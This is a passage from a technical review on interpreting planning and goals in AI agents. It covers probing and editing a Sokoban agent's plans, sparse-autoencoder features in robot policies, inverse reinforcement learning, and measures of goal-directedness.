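In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every target square holds a box. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Programs that play games like this well often search ahead using an explicit model of the rules. In 2019 Guez and colleagues built a network that had no such model but rivalled programs that did. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that these agents perform better with extra computation. This looks like planning, though a large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour.

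In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of one of these agents. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Their agent plays on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

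What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares around it, so the team guessed that the agent might store its plan square by square. They chose two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

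Both concepts describe the future, so the team let the agent finish each episode and then labelled the earlier positions. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

The main type of probe reads only the 32 activations that a layer has for a single square. It takes their dot product with a separate vector $w_k$ for each of the five possible answers and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe has only 160 parameters and no access to the rest of the board, so it can't compute a route itself. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observation.

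Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The team therefore calculated an F1 score for each answer and averaged the five scores equally:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For the answer "left", the precision $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of squares labelled "left" that it finds. These are the averages for the middle layer, calculated from the published scores for each answer:

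| Concept | What the probe reads | Agent's activations | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | One square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Letting the probes read activations from more squares hardly improves their scores, which suggests that each part of the plan is stored at its own square. The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of a single square can't show where a box will go. An untrained recurrent network would also mix some information from the rest of the board into each square's activations. But when the probes were retrained on versions of the agent saved every million steps, their scores rose as the agent learned, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the scores.

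The team also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but beat their baseline only modestly. Probing can therefore give evidence against a hypothesis about how an agent plans, at least if the plan would have a simple linear form.

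### How the plan takes shape

The team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' scores improved over those ticks. The scores measure how well the decoded plan predicts what the agent later does, not how good the plan is, but the difference is small for an agent that solves nearly every level.

The decoded plans, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the published examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, which is called bidirectional search. Several routes can grow during the same tick. In one level, the first decoded route pushed a box down into a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. In another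 level, the decoded plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

These corrections are the team's main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and they are the least rigorous part of the case. The team designed the levels to make plans easy to see and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen. A network could also correct a bad route by gradually spreading local constraints across the board, without comparing two complete plans. That might still count as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition, which doesn't specify how an agent must predict consequences.

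The agent also formed plans on boards unlike any in its training. The arrows still joined boxes to targets when there were five or six of each, and even when the team removed the agent from the board. In some of the levels without the agent, the plan later vanished, and the team couldn't explain why.

This is some evidence of a goal-like structure, because the routes lead to the same kind of outcome in very different situations. But the probes detect the route, not whatever makes a target worth reaching. The experiments also didn't separate the targets from features that might have accompanied them in training, whereas Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin. If the agent had learned a proxy for the targets, its plans on these boards might look the same.

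### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses what the probes read, the team edited the activations $g$ at chosen squares by adding one of the probe's own vectors:

$$g'=g+w_k.$$

They designed two types of level, each with a short route and a long one, and rotated and reflected them to make 200 levels of each type. In the first type, the agent had to walk to another part of the board. The team added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the first square of the long route. In the second type, they made similar edits to the route of a box. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would normally avoid. The table shows the success rates, with those for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

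| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between trials, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. A strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever produced it. In the examples the team shows, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

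The "never" vector might mean something closer to "this square is blocked" than "I don't plan to go here". The agent would then take the long route just as it would walk around a wall. The main results combine the two kinds of edit, so they don't show which meaning is right. Either way, the agent uses this information to choose a route many moves long, which is more than the edits to the cheese channels in the maze network showed.

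Across 50 versions of the agent saved during training, those with higher probe scores gained more from five extra steps of computation before moving. This fits the same account, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve at the same time.

### Other agents and another game

Bush and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other Sokoban agents. One had a single layer that ran nine times per move and solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Another had nine layers that ran once per move and solved 94.2%. The third was a standard image-processing network with 24 blocks and no recurrence. Probes could read both concepts in all three agents, and edits to the activations could redirect all three, although the nine-layer and 24-block agents needed vectors four times as large. In the 24-block agent, probes for boxes were most accurate at about layer 10 and those for the agent's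 own path at about layer 16, so the agent may work out where the boxes should go before it works out its own path.

Probe accuracy poorly predicted where edits would work. In the nine-layer agent, edits to box routes succeeded far more often at layer 6 than at layer 8, though probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. In the 24-block agent, edits worked very well at the first layer, though probes were more accurate in later layers.

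This supports the standard objection to probes, that they can detect information the agent doesn't use, as they did in the maze network. The best response is to use a probe to choose where to intervene, and to trust its result only if the intervention has the predicted effect.

The team also trained an agent with the original architecture on Mini PacMan, where the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. They probed for approach directions, as they had successfully done in Sokoban, but found little sign of them. After some experimenting, they could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and changed more often than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues think that even this concept is only a correlate of whatever the agent plans with, and they report no edits that would test it.

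Another objection, which Mini PacMan illustrates, is that the researcher chooses which concepts to look for. If a probe fails, the agent may have no plan, or the researcher may have looked for the wrong concept. Trying many concepts until one works also makes a misleading match more likely. Interventions answer this objection in Sokoban, where intervening on the chosen concepts changed the agent's route, but they have not yet answered it in Mini PacMan.

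### Goals in a language-model agent

Probes have also been useful for agents that receive their goals in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and their layouts ranged from completely open to mazes with no loops. The model saw the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore or remember hidden areas.

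The model made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But behaviour alone can't show whether the model failed on a hard grid because it lost track of the goal or because it couldn't find a path to it.

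The team then added a key. When a locked door blocked the path, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of trials. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these trials, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. A plausible reason is that keys are usually useful in the games and stories the model learned from. An analyst who saw only the trials with a door would have concluded that the model sought the key purely as a means to the goal.

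Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on activations from before and after the model's written reasoning. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The activations held more information about the layout and later moves before the reasoning than after it, when the information was concentrated more on the next move.

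The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes decoded. Comparing the moves with the decoded map can help distinguish a mistaken map from a different goal. For example, if the decoded map puts the goal too far to the left, an unnecessary step to the left is probably a mistake about location. A step away from the goal on both the real grid and the decoded map would be harder to explain as a mistake about location.

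The probes decode only an approximate map, yet 98.7% of the model's moves were optimal in the grids with a key and a door. The model probably uses more precise information than the probes recover, perhaps by rereading the prompt or writing out positions as it reasons.

This is weaker evidence of an internal goal than the Sokoban edits. Only non-linear probes could read the map, and they are more able than linear probes to compute an answer that the model itself hasn't computed. The prompt also included the goal, so finding the goal's location in the activations doesn't show that training instilled a goal. A causal test would change the goal location encoded in the activations and check whether the model headed for the new square.

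### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels to find candidate features. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $\alpha_i$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up learned directions $u_i$ in those amounts. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, apply to robots, training minimises

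$$\mathcal L(x)=\Big\|x-b-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,u_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x),\qquad \alpha_i(x)\ge 0.$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, where $b$ is a learned constant. The second term penalises the use of features. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has more directions than $x$ has dimensions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, which gives a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. It also equals the third direction alone, which gives a penalty of only $\lambda$. If that combination of activity is common, training therefore tends to give it its own feature. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest numbers for each activation.

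A human or another program still has to work out what the features mean. The experimenter's concepts therefore still affect the interpretation, though they can no longer determine which directions the search finds.

### Features that track rules and failures

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on an agent that had to discover a hidden rule. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and one of two rules determines which bucket accepts each shape. Each shape's correct bucket differs between the two rules, so a single attempt shows which rule applies. The agent, a small transformer, was trained first on scripted examples and then with reinforcement learning. It typically tried one rule and switched to the other if the environment rejected the move.

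The team added a third term to the autoencoder's loss:

$$\mathcal L=\|\hat h-h\|^2+\beta\|z\|_1+0.1\,\|G(z)-\ell\|^2.$$

Here $h$ is the agent's activation vector, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, $z$ is the list of feature values, and $\ell$ is the list of the agent's scores for its possible actions. The new term favors features that let a linear function $G$ predict those scores.

The team then selected features with at least 80% precision, meaning that the concept was present at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. At least one of a bucket's selected features was active in every decision that used that bucket. For shapes, the equivalent figure was 78.5% on average. But when at least one of a bucket's features was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average. Combining the features lowered precision because their correct activations overlapped,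 while their false activations occurred in different decisions.

Bucket features are not surprising, because the bucket is also part of the action and the extra term had trained the autoencoder to preserve information about actions. One of the more interesting individual features is active mainly when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right about half the time. But each individual feature that Tan and colleagues show covers one combination of shape and bucket, while a feature for the rule itself should stay active across all four shapes. All this evidence is correlational, since the team doesn't report changing any feature to see whether the agent's moves changed.

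Two robot studies used OpenVLA, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. OpenVLA learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so its features may differ from those that reinforcement learning produces. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 attempts at ten tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on activations from the first layer and used those features to predict failure.

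The predictions had an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen moment from a failed attempt got a higher risk score than one from a successful attempt 81% of the time. Predictions from the original activations did almost as well, at 0.80, so the autoencoder preserved the information about failure without adding much to it.

One feature was unusually active in failed attempts. Of the 30 attempts in which it was strongest, 29 failed, typically with the robot almost motionless beside an object. Task difficulty may explain part of this correlation. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, compared with 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy, so a feature that merely responded to moka pots would predict failure without helping to cause it. However, the 29 failures came from four tasks, so the feature isn't specific to one of them.

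Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when selected features became active. They then tested whether each description could identify new clips in which the feature was active. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. Results varied widely between features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and another scored 0.89, but a shuffled description scored 0.85.

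### Features that change what a robot does

Ahmed and colleagues tested for causation. Before examining the features, they chose a list of concepts, including facts about the scene ("the gripper is near the bowl") and upcoming decisions ("the gripper will close next"). They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was nearly always true when the feature was active, and only if the same held in new episodes.

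To test whether features affect decisions, the team fixed a feature at a high value while the robot ran. They did this in OpenVLA for 14 kinds of arm movement. For 12 of them, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features set to equally large values did not steer the arm.

The named features also helped to describe failures. If the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, for example, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. The method reports an early decision to close if the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not. This explanation is less certain than the steering result, because the features that signal a failure may not have caused it.

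The steering result is the clearest causal evidence for features in any of the robot studies, but these features control movements rather than goals, as the axis modules do in the grid agents. A goal feature would have to change which object the robot went for without impairing its ability to reach objects in different places.

Ahmed and colleagues also disagree with earlier work about how general such features are. Swann and colleagues had concluded that most features in robot policies are memorised, meaning that they are active in a narrow set of scenes, and classed fewer than one in 200 features in OpenVLA as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to averaging activations across each image and instruction before passing them to the autoencoder. They trained theirs on each position separately and found many features whose labels still fit in new episodes. If they are right,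 the common shortcut of averaging, which Rogers and colleagues also used for images, could hide features that an agent relies on.

### Following features through reinforcement learning

An autoencoder can also show how reinforcement learning changes a network, but only if its features stay comparable across versions of the model. If researchers train a new autoencoder for each saved version, feature 12 in one has no connection with feature 12 in the next. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved this by training one autoencoder on activations from every version. They then measured how much each feature's average activity changed between the start and end of the model's training.

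In one study, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was examined as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in late layers than in early ones. Features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps became more active, while those for the people, objects and units in the problems became less active.

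To test whether these changes mattered, the team added the strengthened features to the model from before reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that training had achieved. The share in the required format, correct or not, rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak in performance.

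The features therefore cause much of the measured improvement, but mainly by making the model present its answers in a form the grader recognises. Training for 2,000 more steps also improved the mathematics itself, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when formatting was ignored. The team also found a small group of arithmetic features whose removal substantially reduced accuracy, while removing comparable groups had almost no effect.

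None of these features is obviously a goal. Training rewarded correct answers in the right format, and the format was the easiest part to learn. An analyst who assumed that the most strengthened features represented the purpose of the training would therefore have mistaken a formatting habit for a goal of solving problems.

### Whether the dictionary can be trusted

The shared dictionary ensures that a feature number refers to the same direction throughout one study, but another training run of the autoencoder might find different directions. In the toy example with two neurons, a dictionary without the direction (0.6, 0.8) could still rebuild every activation perfectly, but an analyst using it would not learn that the combination was common. A careful study would train several dictionaries and keep only the features that recur. Comparing separately trained agents is harder, because a direction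 in one network need not correspond to the same direction in another.

Researchers also lack a reliable measure of which dictionary is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. Two of the scores measure how deleting the features most closely linked to a concept affects a probe. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder would have looked better than a finished one.

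Other scores were too noisy to separate similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants from three random starting points each. Only seven of the 34 measurements distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those just measured how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its inputs. On several of the other measurements, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The most reliable score, which uses 113 datasets to test whether a few features can identify a concept, varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it on the same autoencoder.

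These problems affect the choice between dictionaries more than the evidence for particular features. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same naming test on individual neurons, the raw coordinates of the activations and random directions, and none of them produced a name that held in new episodes. Their steering result doesn't depend on a benchmark score either. The features in the rule-learning agent and the failure features that Rogers and colleagues found have no such support, so it is reasonable to ask whether another dictionary, or none, would have led to the same conclusions.

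## Inferring goals from behaviour alone

Probes and sparse autoencoders need access to an agent's activations and must usually be trained anew for each network. Other methods treat the agent as a black box: they put it in various situations and record its choices. These methods work the same way on a convolutional network, a transformer or a hand-written program, even if the weights are private. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this requires strictly less access to the agent than reading its activations, because the activations determine the policy.

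However, very different networks can behave the same way, like the battery-seeking and rule-following robots in their training layouts. Behaviour also doesn't show which part of a network to edit, or what information the agent has but doesn't act on, such as the distant cheese that probes detected in the maze network.

### Two reward functions, one behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is used to infer the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its environment and its optimal behaviour there. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

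A robot moves on a grid of four squares, with a mat at the top left, a battery at the top right and a wall between the two bottom squares. At each step it moves to a neighbouring square or stays put, and collects the reward for the square it ends on. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. From every square, the robot takes the shortest route to the battery and stays there. From the bottom left, this route crosses the mat.

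The robot might get 10 for the battery and either nothing or 6 for the mat. Moving to the battery and staying there is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20, while staying on the mat is worth 12 at most. A robot that values both would therefore also leave the mat for the battery, so the two reward functions produce the same behaviour from every square.

If the wall instead separates the two top squares, a robot at the bottom left is two steps from the battery in one direction and one step from the mat in the other. Going to the battery is worth 10, so a robot that values only the battery goes there, but a robot that values both goes to the mat and stays, because that is worth 12.

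*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) used the same idea in a larger maze, where an agent always took the shortest path to a square $x$. A second maze showed that another square, $y$, was also rewarding. A third showed that the agent preferred $y$ when it was at most four steps away and $x$ was at least eleven away. Most earlier research had inferred rewards from a single fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

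If an agent follows an optimal policy $\pi$, the possible reward functions $R$ are exactly those that satisfy

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, $P_a$ contains the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step (0.5 in the grid). The inequality means that in every state, the agent's chosen action is worth at least as much as any other. Each new environment adds more inequalities, which rule out more reward functions.

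Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh consider this harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities for any policy, because every policy then earns the same. Anyone using the method therefore has to assume that the agent has a goal before inferring which one.

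Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions move the agent between states can recover all the rewards, apart from their units, using few environments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,024 states, finding the best state takes ten environments and finding the worst takes another ten. Seven more are enough to estimate the reward of every other state to within 1% of the range between the best and worst rewards.

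Few experimenters have that much control. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls on a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. They tried many combinations of a single maze and a rule for choosing among the possible reward functions, but even the best combination got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. Their own algorithm uses a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

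### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimal behaviour, but trained agents make mistakes, and some may only have habits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore measured how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. For an agent that can see the full state of its environment, the measure is

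$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the proposed goal, written as a utility function, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ favours actions that lead to higher utility but is otherwise as random as possible. With $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it always takes the best action. The measure uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's actions and compares its predictions with random guessing.

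Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln0.5=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that went there 60% of the time would score 0.02. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. A high score therefore means that the cheese matters to the mouse's choices, but the mouse could be seeking or avoiding it.

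To calculate MEG, the analyst needs the agent's policy or a set of recorded runs, a proposed utility function, and an environment in which to run other policies. If the goal is unknown, the analyst chooses a set of variables that the goal might depend on, and an algorithm searches for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. When a neural network represents the utility function, the search can miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

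MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a goal in the top-right corner. As they made the agent's actions more random, MEG fell towards zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured MEG for an optimal policy at each size. MEG for the true goal dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach by luck. When they measured MEG without specifying the goal, it stayed at about 32 to 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. This is the same ambiguity as before, and MEG resolves it in favour of the narrower goal, whether or not that goal is the right one.

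The score also depends on which variables the analyst considers. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility function can be complicated enough. If the analyst leaves out the variable the agent pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

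The measure also depends on the situations in which the analyst collects the data. In the platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, the goals of reaching the coin and moving right would predict the agent's moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that interventions might separate true goals from ones that coincide with them in familiar situations, but left this to later work. They also hoped to use a network's hidden states as the variables in the utility function, which would extend the measure to the agent's internals.

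Later work has examined both behaviour and network internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a 2025 study of language models by Tom Everitt, one of MEG's creators, and others that tries to separate an agent's willingness from its ability. The researchers estimate what the agent can do in controlled tasks, work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and check how much of them the agent uses. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera looked inside the network, training classifiers to tell from activations whether a model had learned from sparse or dense feedback. They took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, which is debatable.

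### Recovering the environment instead of the goal

Planning combines a goal with a model of the environment to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues addressed the remaining case, using the policy and the goal to infer the model. The experimenter supplies every goal in their method, so it does not reveal the agent's own goals.

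They assume that the environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. The agent must accept goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals, each of which requires it to press the button ten times:

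- Start with action A, and then have the door open at most $k$ times.
- Start with action B, and then have the door open more than $k$ times.

The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the more likely one. In ten presses, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so an optimal agent switches from B to A when $k$ reaches 7. The experimenter subtracts a half from this value and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 0.65 for the probability that a press opens the door. With 100 presses, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

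Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated probability $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with 100 presses has a depth of 201, because each press takes two subgoals and the first action adds one. For the door, with a failure rate of $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.048 with 100 presses and 0.15 with ten. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes reveals nothing, because it can choose perfectly if it knows which action is best, even without knowing any of the probabilities.

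The team tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

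These agents had explicit models of the environment and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model known to exist. It doesn't test the more interesting case of a network trained without an explicit model. The theorem should still apply if such a network is competent enough, but it proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. The method also can't work on the cheese-seeking mouse, because the mouse takes no instructions. Probing may work better on an agent that knows its environment but plans badly, since its poor choices would hide what it knows.

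### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can objectively settle what an agent's goal is, or whether it has one. Their main objection to behavioural measures is that any goal can be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, or may only want to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. In general, it is hard to tell an agent that pursues one set of conditions from an agent that pursues the same set plus one more.

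Another objection is that the available models are too simple. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This seriously limits MEG in practice, and its experiments involve a single agent.

Some of their other examples are less convincing. In one, every direction leads the mouse into a black hole, so they argue that random behaviour would look the same as seeking the black hole. But if every action has the same outcome, MEG is zero, which is correct because the behaviour provides no evidence.

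Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside an agent doesn't solve the problem of identifying its goal, because different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and the goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow can reliably find cheese without representing cheese internally. To test whether goals leave a recognisable trace, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

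That result is weak evidence about agents, because sorting points into two classes isn't much like pursuing an outcome. Raw weights are also a hard place to look, since networks with differently arranged weights can compute the same function. In the Sokoban agent, probes on activations did find plans, and editing those plans changed the agent's route.

The philosophical argument is stronger. Dennett holds that attributing a goal to an agent is justified by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. If he is right, several different attributions can be justified at once, and a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits the agent rather than a property of the agent itself.

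### Judging an attribution by its predictions

Even so, an attribution can be wrong about what the agent will do next. An observer who thinks that the robot values only the battery must predict that it will go to the battery after the wall moves. If it stays on the mat, the attribution is wrong, whichever framework the observer prefers. Experimenters can also settle many questions about more specific versions of a goal by changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first.

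Amin and Singh's theorem shows that, with a fixed list of states and complete control over movement between them, experiments on an optimal agent can narrow the candidates to one reward function, apart from its units. But the experimenter has to choose the list, and if it records where the mat is but not its colour, no experiment based on it can distinguish a robot that seeks mats from one that seeks blue things. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) make the related point in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that the subject of an experiment may not represent the task in the same way as the experimenter. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the result depends on the observer's framework, though the framework determines only which distinctions the observer tests, not how the tests turn out.

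Interventions on activations, like the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans, can provide similar tests. Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of evidence to prove that an agent has a world model can be circular, because expecting sensible responses to the edits already assumes that it has one. The risk is smaller when the prediction is specific enough to fail.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to the agents. But this approach also depends on the observer's choices, because someone has to decide what counts as persistence.

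Successful predictions also don't prove that the agent contains a goal as a separate internal structure. The rule-following robot would pass every test in familiar layouts. Knowing which mechanism the robot uses would help researchers predict what it will do in layouts they can't test.

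## Whether a method or a finding transfers to another network

An analyst who works out how one robot chooses its destination can apply that finding to a second robot only if the second works the same way (finding transfer). Otherwise, the analyst has to repeat the analysis on the second robot, which succeeds only if the method also works there (procedure transfer). Studies of reinforcement-learning agents offer some evidence of procedure transfer, usually after retuning, and much less evidence of finding transfer.

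### From the grids to Pong

Soligo and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds at each penalty strength in each of their three grid tasks. On average, the modules became more isolated as the penalty grew, and their correlation alignment rose from 0.24 to about 0.8. The procedure split the networks into modules fairly reliably, but these averages don't show that the modules did the same jobs in every run. The evidence that they did comes from diagrams of a few runs per task and from the three networks in which the team disabled modules.

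In those diagrams, the obstacle tasks always produced one module per axis. In the "go to key" runs where one action lost its connections, the detection algorithm still separated a horizontal module from a vertical one, but one of them controlled movement in only one direction. With that modest exception, the axis modules recurred across runs and tasks. However, the tasks are closely related, with the same kinds of input and moves and the same network size.

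Pong was a harder test, and the procedure transferred only after retuning. The agent received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the position and velocity of the ball. The team kept the distance offset and the neuron-swapping settings from the grids, but halved the hidden layers to 16 neurons, made the learning rate 50 times smaller, delayed the penalty until 40% of the way through training and searched for a new penalty strength. Because the paddle moves along one axis and the network formed only one module, we can't tell from Pong whether an agent's modules generally divide by axis.

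The sparse network could win every game with 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the network trained without a penalty. It kept strong connections to the opponent's position, which is a good guide to the ball's height because the opponent's paddle always follows the ball. An agent that relies on this guide may fail against an opponent that moves differently. When the team retrained the agent without the opponent's position, it could still win every game, though its scores varied more at some penalty strengths.

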